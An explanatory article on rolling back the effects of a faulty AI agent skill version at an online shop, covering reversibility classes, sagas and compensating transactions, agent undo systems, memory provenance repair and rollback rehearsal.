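| Items marked as refunded that the customer kept | Reversible | Write the old status back | Whatever others did after reading the wrong status |
| A £60 overpayment | Compensable | Ask for the money back | Customers who don't reply, and the cost of asking |
| An email with the wrong amount | Irreversible | Send a correction | The customer has read the first email |
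| A note in the agent's memory | Reversible | Delete it | Conclusions the agent drew from it |
| A skill built from the faulty runs | Reversible if the shop kept the other runs | Rebuild it without them | Whatever the agent did with it |
| A model trained on those runs | Reversible if the shop kept a checkpoint | Load the checkpoint and retrain | Whatever the agent did with the model |

A tool's name isn't enough to determine the class. Waghmare and Sufi had test programs close browser tabs that contained unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three browsers.

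### Undo commands that destroy later work

The same study includes well-documented cases of undo going wrong, staged with artificial data. In one, an agent saved a change to a project in Git, the version-control system, and a colleague then saved another. The command to go back one step removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place. In another case, the agent created a database table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table was a perfect undo if measured by whether the database returned to its original state, but it also erased the colleague's row.

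Restoring a saved copy of a whole file also erased every later edit. A three-way merge, which compares the saved file with the agent's version and the current one, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if the two were in different paragraphs. If both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

The shop faces the same choice with its order records. Restoring Monday's copy of the database would delete two days of orders. A much safer fix would change an item's status from "refunded" back to "delivered" only where version 7 wrote "refunded" and nobody has edited the record since. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, conditional updates like this restored the old value in untouched records and left edited ones alone. They did not test what happens when somebody edits a record at the same moment as the update.

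### Transactions and sagas

Databases avoid much of this clean-up with transactions. A transaction is a group of steps where either all take effect or none do, and other users normally can't see its results until it commits, or becomes final. This works well for jobs that take milliseconds, but a longer job holds database resources and delays other users.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect at once and has a compensating transaction that can amend it. Suppose a saga has four steps, $T_1$ to $T_4$, with compensations $C_1$ to $C_4$. If $T_4$ fails without taking effect, the system runs

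$$T_1,\;T_2,\;T_3,\;C_3,\;C_2,\;C_1$$

The order in which changes are undone can affect the result. Suppose a customer has £100 of store credit, the agent adds £20, and a promotion then adds 10%, making £132. Undoing the promotion first gives $132/1.1=120$, and subtracting the £20 then gives the correct £100. Subtracting the £20 first gives £112, and undoing the promotion then gives $112/1.1\approx101.82$.

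The drawback of a saga is that other people and programs can use its early results before it finishes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when several agents' actions interleave, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

Compensation is also often partial. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a holiday. The agent can get a full refund for the flight, but must pay a fee to cancel the hotel and can't recall the confirmation email. A sensible saga therefore leaves the email until last. The shop's sequence already does this, but the order didn't help because no step failed. The agent paid £80, reported success and moved on to the email.

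### Undo systems for agents

*GoEX* (2024), an early attempt at undo for language-model agents, proposed letting people check an agent's actions after the fact and roll them back, while limiting the damage any action could do. *SagaLLM* (2025) applied sagas to groups of agents, using a dependency graph to order the compensating actions. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM relies on a language model to write those actions.

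In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) moved most of the work of undoing an agent's actions into ordinary code. Their system logs every tool call and looks up the tool that reverses it, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". It uses a language model only if nobody has declared such a pair. If retries and alternatives fail, the system undoes the actions, reversing each one before those it depended on.

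Their hardest test asked an agent to book flights for three people. The third booking was set to fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. Ordinary agents failed all three runs, the team's repaired copy of SagaLLM succeeded once, and RAC succeeded twice. With a stronger reasoning model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the results suggest that agents can't yet reliably cancel two bookings.

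RAC also treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a tool that reverses it. This is risky because some actions, such as sending an email, have side effects but can't be undone. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier is safer because it treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible by default.

Other systems delay outside effects so that there is less to undo. Atomix carries out reversible actions immediately but holds emails and transfers until the whole transaction is ready to commit. In one test it released all 500 valid messages and none of 500 invalid ones. In another, with faults injected into 30% of tool calls, agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks (57%) without leaving errors behind. Replaying from a checkpoint did about as well, with 16 of 30, while most other alternatives managed 0% to 7%.

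*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps an agent's local changes in a temporary copy and its outside effects in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it checks how the results of the task's steps feed into one another. Of 45 workflows that each led to a policy violation, Cordon stopped all 45 before commit, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14.

Both systems would have released the £80 refund unless somebody had added a check against the warehouse's records, because nothing in the run looked like a failure. Both treat a payment as final after commit. The shop could hold refunds in its outbox for longer, for example by releasing them each evening after somebody has looked at the day's total. If that person caught the fault on Tuesday evening, Tuesday's refunds would need no compensation, but every customer would wait longer for their money.

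Compensating actions can go wrong too. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a request takes effect but the confirmation is lost. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5% of workflows under normal conditions. In the cases they could normally complete, they recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7% of the time. Simply retrying the request repeated its external effect in 53% of trials. Commercial models showed a similar gap between normal work and recovery.

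The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. In the main test, agents recovered every time and duplicated nothing on the three services that supported these keys. If the shop's clean-up involves payments, such as paying the difference to customers who received too little, each payment should have its own key.

### Finding everything that came from version 7

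To know what to undo, the shop needs provenance, a record of what each thing came from. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect back to the stored records that justified it, so that the shop can trace a bad record to a limited list of effects to compensate. Such links seem rare, since only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offer any rollback mechanism.

With good records, the shop can start at version 7 and list the runs that loaded it, then the payments, emails and notes from those runs, then any skills or training sets built from the notes. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) automates this for whatever the agent has stored. It first withdraws everything derived from the bad source, so that the agent can't use it during the repair. It then rebuilds items from sound sources, tests them, and restores an item only if it and any withdrawn items it relies on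 have passed.

Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items available after a source changed. MemoRepair left none, though this follows from its design as long as the provenance is complete. It restored 5% to 45% of the candidates for repair, depending on the benchmark and the type of change. Attempting every possible repair would have restored only slightly more, so the shop should expect to lose much of what the agent had stored.

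Trained add-ons need a separate repair. Zhao and colleagues tested this with an adapter trained on tool-use data. Withdrawing the stored items left the adapter's weights unchanged. After the adapter was trained to forget the bad data, 83.4% of later actions still used invalid information because the stored items remained available. The shop would have to withdraw the stored items and either train the adapter to forget the bad data or go back to an earlier adapter.

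### Deciding what to keep, recheck or delete

A conclusion can be correct even if it came from a bad source. Suppose a shop gives free delivery to members and to anyone who has spent over £100, and the agent has noted that a customer qualifies, based on a wrong spending total. If the customer is a member, they still get free delivery after the total is corrected.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated supply-chain assistant that answered yes-or-no questions. They found that only about a quarter of the conclusions drawn from a corrected fact were wrong. Even with the fact corrected, leaving those wrong conclusions in memory lowered accuracy on later questions from 99.6% to 90.7%.

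Provenance therefore only needs to include a certificate, a set of sources that guarantees the conclusion by itself, and not every source. For example, membership is a certificate for free delivery. When a language model recorded only the sources that mattered to each conclusion, following its links from a corrected fact reached only about half of everything downstream in the longest chains of reasoning. The same links reached at least 95% of the wrong conclusions, while an equal number of links chosen at random reached about two thirds. Chae and colleagues also prove that certificates are sufficient, but their proof assumes that the agent applies fixed rules correctly, which won't always be true for notes about customers.

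*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test that keeps a conclusion if at least one of its sources is unaffected. This works for free delivery, where either reason is enough. It fails when a conclusion needs both sources, such as a note that a customer is owed £80 because the parcel has arrived and the returned goods cost £80. If the price was wrong, the test would still keep the note because the record of the parcel's arrival is unaffected.

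In 150 constructed cases, the paper's method corrected the agent's answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model chose what to repair. But 26.6% of the cases it corrected failed again when the same request ran on the repaired memory, compared with 12.1% of those corrected by the model's repairs. Rerunning nearly every step cut the repeat failure rate to 7.1% but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls are probably worthwhile for refunds.

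### Good work built on a bad version

Suppose the shop built a skill for damaged parcels on Tuesday from 40 conversations, three of which used version 7. Somebody then used that skill to build another for claims against suppliers. If the shop deletes everything that depends on version 7, it loses both skills. Database engineers call this a cascading rollback, in which undoing one piece of work forces them to undo whatever used its results.

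Rebuilding a faulty skill is usually better than deleting it. The shop could withdraw both skills, rebuild the parcel skill from the other 37 conversations and test it, then recheck the supplier skill against the rebuilt version. The rebuilt skill may handle orders with several items less well if the three excluded conversations were the only ones about such orders. The shop can limit how many skills a future fault affects by waiting a week or so before it builds anything from a new version's runs.

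Tracing also works only if somebody recorded the links. When Zhao and colleagues randomly removed 1% of them, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, because one missing link can hide everything beyond it. For example, if an item lies at the end of a single chain of 20 links and each has a 1% chance of being missing, the chance of losing the trail is

$$1-0.99^{20}\approx0.18$$

A skill's influence through the agent's context is especially easy to miss. The agent might load version 7 of the skill for one customer and later, in the same session, save a general note that orders of several items get full refunds. If the harness records only the sources that the agent cites, nothing connects the note to the skill. Wang and colleagues don't treat a step as contaminated just because it came later, since most later work is unrelated.

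To be more cautious, the shop could recheck everything the agent wrote in a session after loading version 7. The harness can record each load without relying on the model, because the harness itself puts the skill in the context. Many of the checks would be unnecessary, but few sessions should need rechecking if the shop catches the fault early.

### What a contract should say about undoing

A contract that states only a skill's preconditions and postconditions doesn't help undo what the agent did with it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that a skill list reversible and irreversible file changes as separate permissions. A change counts as reversible only if it goes through a buffer that the surrounding software (the harness) can roll back. Unless somebody has verified the skill, a person must approve each irreversible action. *L3M* (2026) has a category between reversible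 and irreversible for actions such as saving a change to a local Git branch, where the harness can restore the agent's own state but others may already have seen the result.

These labels help to decide when the agent should stop and ask, but they don't explain how to correct an overpayment. For each effect, the refund skill's contract should also state:

- what the agent must save beforehand, such as the item's old status and the payment reference
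- which action reverses or offsets the effect, who may take it, and by when
- what will remain afterwards
- when to stop and ask a person, for example if somebody has edited the record since

In the five-plane architecture, permission for an action should also include permission for its compensation. The shop could then correct order statuses on Wednesday without waiting for new approvals. A person should probably still decide whether to ask customers to return money.

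### Rehearsing the rollback

In *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises operators to choose a last known good configuration in advance. This may not be the previous version, which might have gone live only an hour earlier. If the shop had released version 6 on Monday morning, version 5 could be the safer choice. AWS also recommends automating the rollback, aiming to finish it in under five minutes, and practising it every quarter.

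Its advice to start a new version on 5% to 10% of traffic would help the shop most with the clean-up. If version 7 would have issued 200 wrong refunds across all customers, it would have issued about 10 to 20 with that limited release. However, fewer errors can take longer to notice, so the shop would have to watch the new version's refunds closely.

The guidance covers the agent's configuration but not the effects of its actions, so the shop should add those effects to the rehearsal. It could issue a wrong refund to a test account, let the agent send the email and save a note, and then check whether staff can find the refund, email and note using only the version number, and correct them.
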